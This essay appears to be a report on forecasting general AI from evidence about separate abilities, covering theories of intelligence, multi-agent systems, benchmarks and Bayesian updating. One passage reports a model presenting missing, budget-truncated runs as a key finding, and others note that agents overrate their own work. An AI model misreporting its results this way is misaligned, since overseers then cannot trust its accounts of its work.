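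Tomašev and colleagues also allow a weaker kind of patchwork, in which people do narrow expert tasks while AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. They acknowledge that including people arguably makes the idea trivial. Forecasters should specify which kind of patchwork they mean, because people can fill almost any gap in a machine's abilities.

### Calculators and mathematicians

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think accumulating skills is the wrong way to get intelligence. A calculator contains many efficient procedures, but it can't draw an analogy between them or adapt one to a new purpose. They write that a gifted mathematician is "clearly not just a vast assemblage of diverse calculators". They define intelligence as doing "more with less", and their model example is the inverse square law, under which strength falls to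 a quarter when the distance from a source doubles. This one idea applies to gravity, electric forces and sound.

They support this with a comparison of people and monkeys. Both can learn by trial and error which symbols go together when the pairings depend on a hidden context, and both develop a pattern of brain activity that represents the context. But people can develop that pattern within minutes if somebody explains the task in words.

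In *Emergence is Overrated*, Kilov (2026) replies that this standard would exclude most human thinking. He proposes that general AI could be an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles. He argues that if people count as intelligent even though their expertise is narrow and brittle, such a system should count too.

Kilov cites extensive evidence on human expertise, including a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody mentioned that it was relevant, only 3 of 15 people found the solution.

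Experts don't do much better than non-experts outside their routines. Radiologists were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Surgeons' years of practice didn't predict their scores on a surgical simulator. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the best players had the most trouble adapting, and experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law.

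These results show that human performance is specialised, but much less about learning. A bridge expert confused by new rules can practise them, whereas a collection of special skills needs somebody or something to add another skill. Gick and Holyoak's study supports both sides. In other experiments, the researchers told people to use the story as a hint. In one, 100% solved the problem, and in another, 76% found at least part of the solution. That is a lot of improvement from a few words, as Krakauer and colleagues would expect. Kilov's partial answer is that using an analogy also takes knowledge of the subject. In a study of mathematical problems, only 50% to 68% of students succeeded even after learning which numbers corresponded.

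Kilov concedes that there is real transfer between fields, such as the inverse square law, but he thinks it is rare and that most creative success comes from producing many ideas and keeping the few that work. His argument from consistency, though, is mainly about what deserves to be called intelligent. A system with only a collection of special skills could deserve that label and still be unable to do an unfamiliar job.

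Krakauer and colleagues also concede that brute force can do anything an elegant algorithm can, so a system might become general by doing "more with more". But a job with twenty yes-or-no conditions has over a million variants. Writing a separate routine for each would be impractical, whereas a few principles might cover them all. Compact ideas therefore matter to whether general AI is feasible, even for someone who doesn't care what counts as intelligence.

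It is hard to tell from test scores whether language models have such ideas. A small model trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider this possible evidence of a compact model, but they note that another study described the same representation as a large "bag of heuristics". They regard emergent intelligence in language models as unproven, and they want evidence from inside the networks because a network could succeed at tasks using either one.

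### What part of a general system is worth

Even if general intelligence has parts, a system with most of them might not be mostly general. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) uses "cognitive synergy" to describe thinking processes that help each other when they get stuck. For example, a program looking for a proof might face far too many possible next steps, and another process might narrow the search by recalling which step worked in a similar case. Each process alone would run into the combinatorial explosion that troubled Lighthill.

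In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) imagined a general system that needs ten components. With eight of them it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might do hardly anything. They also suggested that parts designed to help each other are harder to build than parts designed for one task. If so, some narrow program will beat an unfinished general system on any test. Narrow successes and a general project's lack of success would then both be weak evidence of how close a general system is.

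Interactions between pairs of components wouldn't be enough to cause such a collapse. If all the value came equally from pairs, a system with eight of the ten components would keep 28 of the 45 pairs, or 62% of the value, and one with six would keep a third. If every group of two or more components contributed equally, a system with eight would keep only 24% of the value, and one with six less than 6%. So the strong version of the hypothesis requires large groups of components to depend on each other simultaneously.

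Goertzel and Wigmore say they haven't proved anything. Their hypothesis could be used to excuse any project that has nothing to show, although they say they would welcome a good measure of partial progress. The development of language models since then counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, because these models became useful for many kinds of work long before anyone could call them general. A defender could answer that they are still narrow systems and will stall, but that gets harder to believe as a single model does more kinds of work.

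### The first-step fallacy

A method that succeeds early may also never reach the goal. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who worked on machine translation, called the assumption that it will the "fallacy of the successful first step". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the fallacy famous in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Two AI researchers had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal, and Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon.

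One program he criticized was STUDENT, a 1960s program that solved algebra problems written in English. It split sentences at words such as "times" and "equals" and turned the pieces into equations. Given the phrase "the number of times I went to the movies", it would try to multiply "the number of" by "I went to the movies". Its creator, Daniel Bobrow, acknowledged such limits but still called it a first step towards communicating with computers in natural language. The accusation is fair here, because STUDENT worked only because algebra removes most of the ambiguity of ordinary English, and that ambiguity was the main obstacle to the larger goal.

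Mitchell described the fallacy in 2021 as the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. She gave three examples of systems that people had hailed as steps towards something bigger: the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3. Deep Blue and Watson did not develop into general systems, but developers reached today's general-purpose models largely by scaling up the same kind of network as GPT-3 and training it further. The fallacy is a good reason not to assume that a first step leads to the goal, but nobody could have used it in 2021 to predict which of the three systems would lead there.

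A method can also fail to reach an achievable goal. Dreyfus counted early predictions about computer chess and mathematics among AI's failures, but computers have since beaten the world chess champion and proved important theorems. They did so later than predicted, and the programs that succeeded made little use of shortcuts like STUDENT's.

Dreyfus distinguished two reasons progress might slow down. Each gain might take more effort than the last, as when an object approaches the speed of light, or researchers might need an entirely different technique. *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) offers a way to rule out the need for a different technique. If a provably general method can solve every problem up to some level of complexity, then raising that level is real progress. This answers the objection that a different technique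 is needed, but not the one about increasing effort. A method that searches through all short programs has about twice as many to try for every extra bit of length, so it could be the right technique and still never solve very complex problems.

Without further evidence, the accusation would apply to every unfinished project, since none of its steps has yet reached the goal. The Wright brothers' gliders had no engine, but the brothers used them to solve control problems that they also had to solve for powered flight. A critic should be able to name the restriction that made an early success possible, and a defender should be able to show that the method still works when that restriction is relaxed. STUDENT failed this test for years, but language models have passed it repeatedly, most clearly when models trained to predict text turned out to be able to translate and write programs.

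### A problem that no specialist covers

A new problem distinguishes these positions better than a familiar one does. At an imagined polar research station, the greenhouse lettuces keep wilting although the moisture log shows wet soil. The cause is a new radio transmitter. Whenever it is on, it makes the moisture sensor read "wet", so the controller skips the watering. The station's AI system has specialists in plant disease, irrigation and radio equipment, but none in wilting caused by a radio.

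In Kilov's archipelago, the plant specialist would probably take wilting in wet soil as a familiar sign of root rot and recommend less water, which would make things worse. The system could still recover by trying many changes and keeping whatever helps, which is how Kilov thinks people often make discoveries. Such trial and error is acceptable when a wrong guess would only ruin a tray of lettuce, but not when it could kill someone.

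According to Drexler, when a task falls into a gap between tiles, a service that trains new services can fill it, using extra data and computing the first time. If that fails, a slower system that uses more resources can carry out AI research to find a suitable design. But a greenhouse with a few weeks of logs offers very little training data, so it might be a long time before the station had its new specialist. In a patchwork, the orchestrator could instead combine the existing specialists, provided that some agent questioned the sensor.

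If Fodor is right, all these arrangements will have trouble unless something can connect the radio schedule with the lettuces, since nobody would have marked the schedule as relevant to plants. On Goertzel's view, a reasoning process that keeps blaming root rot might need a pattern-finding process to notice that the plants wilt after long transmissions, and neither would solve the problem alone. Krakauer and colleagues would expect an intelligent system to solve it using the general idea that transmitters can disturb nearby electronics, which the system would either already have or pick up from one sentence.

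A current general-purpose model might well work out the answer from the logs, because it learned about both root rot and radio interference from its training text. That would be good evidence that a dedicated specialist isn't needed, but weaker evidence that the model can cope with something new, because its training data may include similar cases and outsiders usually can't inspect it.

The positions also give different weights to a newly demonstrated narrow skill.

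| Position | What one more narrow skill adds |
|---|---|
| Drexler's services | One more tile; a proven ability to train new services would add far more |
| Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork | Something, if other agents can find the skill and use it |
| Kilov's archipelago | Direct progress, but perhaps only one module of the millions required |
| Fodor's central reasoning | Little, unless the skill can draw on whatever else the system knows |
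| Krakauer and colleagues' "more with less" | Little, unless the same ideas also solve a different kind of problem |
| Goertzel's synergy | Little, until most of the other components are present and helping each other |

Drexler disagrees with Krakauer and colleagues about what intelligence is, but their views suggest much the same experiment. Researchers could give a system a series of unfamiliar jobs and record how much data, computing and human help it needed to learn each one. If it needed as much for the hundredth job as for the first, the system would be a collection of skills that somebody has to keep extending. If it needed less and less, even for jobs that had little in common, it would be reusing what it had learned, and each new skill would be evidence about untested ones.

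## How AI systems combine abilities, and how they do on whole jobs

Developers can give a system several abilities by training one model broadly. If such a model traces wilting lettuces to a radio transmitter, it has used botany and electronics on the same problem without anyone connecting a plant module to a radio module. Developers can also connect modules that different teams built, or have a model direct tools and other agents. In each case, a forecaster needs to know what joins the abilities and who has to build it.

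### Connecting separate modules

A cognitive architecture is a fixed arrangement of modules meant to support a whole mind. In ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed over several decades, separate modules handle vision, hand movements, memory for facts and the current goal. Each module has a buffer that holds one item, and a central set of if-then rules can read only the buffers. If a screen shows 3 + 4, for example, the vision module puts the problem in its buffer. A matching rule requests the answer from memory, the memory module puts 7 in its own buffer, and another rule makes the hand module press the 7 key.

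The architecture combines abilities entirely through its buffers and rules. The buffers stay the same from job to job, but a researcher usually writes new rules for each job, so any particular working program is mostly not general, even though the architecture is.

Early self-driving cars used a pipeline instead. Sensors fed a perception module that listed the objects around the car, a prediction module estimated where they would go, a planner chose a path, and a controller steered. Engineers had to design every connection. Stanley, the Stanford car that won the 2005 desert race, ran about 30 modules, and connecting its lasers to its camera software took real invention. The lasers could map the ground reliably only to about 22 metres, which limited the car's safe speed to about 25 mph. The camera had a much longer range, but its software couldn't distinguish road from scrub. The engineers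 used the ground that the lasers had found drivable to continually train the camera software, so the car could recognise drivable ground further ahead and go faster.

A poor connection between an AI system's components can be fatal. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. US accident investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its classification of her kept changing between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the prediction software discarded her earlier movements, so it never identified that she was crossing. Discarding that history might have been harmless with a perception module that rarely changed its labels, but this one changed them repeatedly. The investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash.

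Kurshan (2023), in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, complained that most developers were expanding narrow AI in the hope of completing the list of abilities, while paying almost no attention to the design of the whole system. Kurshan wanted systems that learn their own architecture, and thought it very risky to leave critical design goals to emerge from training. That may be a good warning about safety, but it has been a poor guide to where breadth would come from.

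### Training one model on many tasks

Gato, which DeepMind published in 2022, was an early attempt to train one network to do many tasks instead of combining separate systems. DeepMind converted words, images, joint angles and button presses into sequences of tokens, mixed the data from 604 tasks, and trained a network of about 1.2 billion parameters to predict the next token. To play a game, the network received the screen as tokens and produced a button press. The same weights also captioned photographs, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Gato seldom excelled, but it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

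Gato still depended on specialist programs, which supplied much of its training data for games and simulated robots. Developers had trained each specialist on one task, so adding a task of that kind meant building another specialist first.

Large language models removed most of that dependence. Developers first train the network to predict text, then train it on instructions, conversations and problems with checkable answers. Each step adjusts the same weights, where most of the integration happens. The rest happens in the text the model processes when someone uses it.

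This probably produced such breadth because people had already combined the abilities in the training text. An engineer's report on a collapsed bridge mixes physics, law and chronology, sometimes in one sentence, and a network can't predict it well without handling all three together. Nobody had to define an interface between the physics and the law, or use Deep Blue's code to get a model that plays some chess. The list of narrow champions was a fair guide to what computers could do, but it gave almost no indication of how one system would come to do those things.

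Robot control is a recent example. Until this autumn, the leading systems were designed specifically for it, but large language models now hold the top two places in the ranking described in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Across five benchmarks, the best system can now reliably finish (at least four times in five) 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground, which sells evaluations, credits the acceleration to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. It adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

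### Having a model direct tools and agents

Here the model works in a loop. It reads the goal and writes a request, such as a search query, a piece of code or a message to another agent. Ordinary software, often called a scaffold or harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then writes the next request, and the loop continues until the model marks the job as done.

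Using a language model to call the tools partly overcomes a limit of the simple router, which sent chessboards to a chess engine and proteins to a structure predictor but couldn't do anything with the predictor's answer. The predictor is the same, but the language model can read the confidence score that comes with a predicted structure and, if the score is too low, search for a laboratory measurement instead.

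By September 2026, AI systems were using other capable models as tools. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes early testers who used more than 20 billion tokens on practical engineering tasks. They found that the model could assign work to several subagents at once, including agents running other models, and evaluate the results.

| Route | Where the joining happens | What a new kind of job needs |
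|---|---|---|
| Separate modules | Interfaces and rules that engineers write | New rules or interfaces, sometimes new modules |
| One broadly trained model | Shared weights, and the text the model is processing | Often only instructions, otherwise more training |
| Model directing tools and agents | The model's text, and the scaffold around it | A suitable tool, and a model that knows when to use it |

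Most leading systems now combine the last two routes. A patchwork of specialists, with no single general agent, would rely only on directed agents.

### Can a model use two skills together?

A model that has two skills may not be able to combine them. Several experiments have tested this directly, mostly with models much smaller than today's leading ones.

In December 2025 Simon Park, Simran Kaur and Sanjeev Arora studied Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, their models solved puzzles with more numbers than those in training and with trees of unfamiliar shapes. The models did worst on trees with most of the calculations on the right, even compared with left-heavy trees that had the same number of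 levels. So the difficulty of a combination depended on how its parts were arranged, not just on how many there were.

Lifan Yuan and colleagues (September 2025) controlled the model's prior knowledge more tightly by inventing functions that rearrange strings of letters and giving them meaningless names. They first taught an eight-billion-parameter Llama model what each function did. Then they hid the definitions and rewarded the model for solving problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model then solved problems with deeper nesting than any it had practised. Neither reinforcement learning on single functions nor training the model to imitate correct solutions to the nested problems had this effect. The ability to combine skills also transferred to Countdown, provided the model already had the basic skills that Countdown requires.

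Using *OMEGA*, a set of mathematics problems they released in June 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues trained models on two skills separately, then tested them on problems that needed both. Reinforcement learning brought clear gains on harder problems of a familiar kind, but only limited gains on the combined problems.

I think these results differ because Sun's models had practised the skills separately, while Yuan's had practised combining them. If so, combining is partly a skill of its own, which a model can learn on one set of abilities and reuse on another. Two separate demonstrations don't include this skill, so they are weaker evidence that a system could combine the abilities. But the skill seems to be learnable without teaching every combination, which is encouraging for anyone trying to build a general system.

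In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that combined two facts, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Justin Bieber was born. They also asked for each fact separately. When a model had answered both separate questions correctly, it still got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. This share, called the "compositionality gap", didn't shrink as the models got larger, because bigger models improved at single facts faster than at combining them. Prompting a model to write out and answer follow-up questions before giving its final answer narrowed the gap, so the gap was partly a result of how people used the models. Today's models do something similar by default when they reason before answering.

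### When a team of agents beats one

Splitting a job among agents brings back some of the interfaces that a single model avoids. To measure the effect, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025): agents working independently, agents under a coordinator, agents talking to each other as equals, and a hybrid. They tested 180 configurations across three model families and four benchmarks, with standardised tools and token budgets.

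Teams of agents with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and competitors in parallel. Every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step changes what is possible next. Coordination also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Independent agents multiplied errors about 17 times and coordinated ones about four times, since a coordinator can catch a mistake before others build on it.

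The 45% threshold comes from 2025 models and may not hold for others. Some threshold makes sense, because every message between agents uses tokens that could have gone into the work, and a strong single agent has less to gain from working with others.

Token use also explains part of an earlier result that was more favorable to teams. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of a smaller model beat Opus 4 alone by 90% on an internal test of research questions. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a public test of web browsing, token use alone accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. A team can be a good way to use many tokens on a question with many separate leads, which isn't quite the same as agents complementing each other's skills.

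Mert Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), read the records of seven multi-agent systems and sorted their failures into 14 types. A little over 40% of the failures came from the system's design, as when an agent ignored its role, repeated finished steps or kept going when it should have stopped. About a third arose between agents, as when one didn't pass on information another needed, or guessed at an unclear request instead of asking. In the rest, the system didn't check the result properly. Clearer roles and better checks helped somewhat, but many failures remained.

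Many of these are faults of organisation that also occur in badly run offices. The models often had the ability each step required, and the faults could not have been predicted from a record of a single agent's skills.

### What scores on separate tests predict

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models' scores on benchmarks in different fields had a typical correlation of about 0.7, and that the correlation was slightly higher within the same field. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score rises exactly in line with the other, and 0 would mean that there is no such relationship. A model that does well in mathematics will therefore usually do well in programming too. Because a collection of unrelated narrow programs would not show this pattern, it is evidence that one broad ability lies behind much of the progress.

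But part of the correlation comes from time. A sample that runs from 2023 to 2025 contains weak old models and strong new ones, and developers improved nearly everything in between. Differences between fields stand out more among models released at about the same time. Lee compared two such models on Epoch's capabilities index in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, but trailed it in software engineering by 164 to 167. Gaps this small are weak evidence, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gave Fable 5.1 an overall score of 166, the same as Astra's in Lee's comparison.

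Other tests show the same unevenness. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 professional tasks but called it bad at software engineering. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "jagged" for models that perform like experts on hard tasks but fail at some tasks most people find simple. It proposes publishing a profile of each model's strengths and weaknesses.

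When models' scores on separate abilities correlate highly with their success on whole jobs, the scores can rank the models correctly without showing whether any of them can do the work. Suppose five models score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a test and complete 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of a set of whole jobs. The correlation is perfect, but the best model still fails 95% of the jobs.

Epoch gave six AI models 11 tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every output. In November, Hong tested the next versions, which top Epoch's capabilities index, and found that they didn't meet the employee standard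 either (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A model this capable could surely explain what a token budget does if asked, but it didn't use that knowledge when it interpreted its own data.

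Hong and colleagues had also removed a simple chart-making task from the set, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt and Epoch now partly automates it. This was a sensible way to keep the test useful, but it means the reported average leaves out the clearest success.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark that comes closer than most to an end-to-end test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the benchmark contains 240 paid projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, in fields including 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours of human work and the average 28.9, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. An agent receives the client's brief and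 files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's to decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The latest results, in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, are 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. News reports in July 2026 gave 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元 explained that US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects, and that it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the rest. The newer figure matches 38 successes out of 240. Fable 5 has had two successors since, so the best current score is probably higher.

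The projects show why good parts don't guarantee an acceptable whole. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Each file showed some skill, but the client needed a picture of the model.

Some failures look more like missing abilities than trouble combining existing ones. The Center for AI Safety mentions two jobs that a professional does quickly and current agents can't do: transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game. The index doesn't separate the two kinds of failure, so a forecaster can't tell from a success rate of 15.8% how much of the remaining work is combining abilities and how much is acquiring them.

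Success also stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took humans longer, so time horizons fit this mixture of jobs poorly, even though they work well for software. An agent may finish in minutes coding work that takes a human hours, then get stuck on a task that a musician can do in a morning.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It calibrated the agent on older models' work, of which human judges had accepted 3.3%, and then used the agent to judge newer models' work.

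| Model | Human judges | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked the models almost correctly but accepted more than twice as much as it should have. It would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes to expose the fake bathroom picture, and agents are still weak at operating 3D software. Any whole-job result that an AI system graded may therefore be too high.

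### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the estimates by task length. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

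The October figure of 35% is higher than the roughly 21% we would expect if each longer task were two of the shorter ones in a row, with independent chances of success. This suggests either that agents recover from some mistakes or that researchers choose carefully which long tasks to delegate. The choice of tasks did change between March and October, and OpenAI can't say how much of the improvement came from that.

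The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time on complex code for inference, the software that runs finished models for users. An average of 46% does not describe performance on either job. A project that needed one of each would succeed about 20% of the time if the two outcomes were independent. Someone who had seen only the monitoring results would expect a much higher rate.

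Definitions of success also vary. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* summarises OpenAI's September figures, which showed that over the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a small part of what the agents did. A person who redirects an agent is acting as part of the controller, so a success rate that includes such cases measures the person and the agent together.

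### One model, two scores

Even when no person is involved, a score reflects both the model and its setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the result (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%.

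A setup determines, among other things, how a model receives the state of a game and what it can keep from one move to the next. Both scores are genuine. The 100% shows that GPT-6.2 Astra can handle every game in the test with suitable software around it, which makes the result technically feasible today in this report's terms. The 70.3% is a better estimate of how the model does when a user connects it in the ordinary way. The difference of almost 30 points comes from integration work that people did outside the model.

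The choice of setup can also reverse a ranking. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, another post from November, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, higher than GPT-6.2 Astra scored there. Astra's 100% came from a different setup, so comparing it with Fable's 79% would mix the effect of the setup with the difference between the models.

This also makes the rise in the Remote Labor Index harder to interpret. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved the work or the budget ran out. That budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety found the critic especially useful because agents tend to overrate their own work. So some of the jump from 2.5% to 15.8% came from improvements in how the models were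 connected and checked. That progress matters as much as any other to a forecaster interested in what people can build, but it can't be credited to the models alone.

### Work that nobody can check easily

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. A proof checker or a test suite can grade millions of attempts, which gives developers a training signal and a benchmark. Nothing similar exists for deciding which question is worth studying. When Kapoor and colleagues had leading agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

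Judging research looks at least as hard for models as doing it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

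GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Mowshowitz judged it to have very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Theo Browne, an early tester, praised its reviewing, 3D work, computer use and instructions for subagents, but disliked the model as a whole. 新智元's *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026), which reports his comments, also describes a test that ran for seven days without progress. These are impressions from a few demanding users, but they are consistent with the measurements.

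Whether the gap between AI performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing depends partly on how one measures it. Suppose success on checkable tasks rises from 40% to 95% while success on open-ended ones rises from 2% to 16%. The difference grows from 38 to 79 percentage points, but the ratio falls from 20 to about 6. Once success on checkable tasks reaches 100%, any further progress on open-ended ones must narrow the gap.

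There is decent evidence that AI performance on messy whole jobs is catching up in this second sense. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under a year, and success on OpenAI's longer research tasks nearly tripled in seven months. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the level is open to question, but such a steep rise is harder to dismiss.

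Most of that progress is in carrying out work that somebody else has chosen. TASTE shows no sign that models got better at choosing the work between August and November. A better test would be hard to build, because if experts match the labels only 77% of the time, a model that disagrees with a label may be wrong or may have spotted something the experts missed.

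## Turning component evidence into a forecast

A success rate on whole jobs describes systems that people can already test, but a forecast concerns a system that may not exist yet. The forecaster therefore needs a starting estimate and a rule for changing it when new results arrive, and the standard one is Bayes' rule.

### How much a demonstration should count

In its odds form, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

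The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change the odds, however impressive it is. Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 had a ratio close to 1, because fast search was going to beat the world champion at about that time whether general AI was 20 or 200 years away.

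Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that a general system will be working within five years. A model then writes good programs in Python, and over the next few months it does the same in nine other languages. Finally, it passes an end-to-end test by running an unfamiliar month-long project without help. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
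|---|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Nine more languages | 98% each | 96% each | 1.2 in total | 31% |
| End-to-end test | 50% | 10% | 5 | 69% |

The nine later demonstrations together add only four percentage points, because a model that writes good Python will almost certainly manage the other languages whether or not a general system is near. A forecaster who treated all ten as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would have reached 94% before the end-to-end test began.

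The end-to-end test counts for more because the model would probably have failed it if a general system were far away. A failure would have lowered the estimate from 31% to 20%, since its likelihood ratio is 50% to 90%, or 0.56.

Nobody can measure chances like these, and a forecaster who chooses them after seeing the result can get almost any answer. Writing both down beforehand helps prevent this. How the result became public also matters. If a company tried 50 tasks and announced only its ten successes, the evidence is ten successes in 50 attempts, which is much weaker than ten out of ten.

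A forecaster also has to keep track of which system did what. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares the model's results with tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Within days of Huang's statement, OpenAI also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and checked it. The proof is evidence about how near general AI is, but it doesn't count as a mathematical discovery by Astra.

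### Scoring a profile of abilities

A forecaster can score a system on a fixed list of abilities instead of weighing demonstrations as they appear. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together across large numbers of people. Each of the list's ten domains is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

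| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that if the list is fixed in advance, a system can't pass by doing very well on a favourable subset. It also notes that breadth here means covering the domains, which is different from coping with new conditions.

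The total score is a worse guide than the component scores. An average works fairly well for people, because someone who is good at one of these abilities is usually decent at the others. But GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would be a sign of a medical condition in a person. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

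Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tried to repair the total by averaging the same domains more strictly. If s1 to s10 are the scores as percentages, the generalised mean is

((s1^p + s2^p + … + s10^p) / 10)^(1/p)

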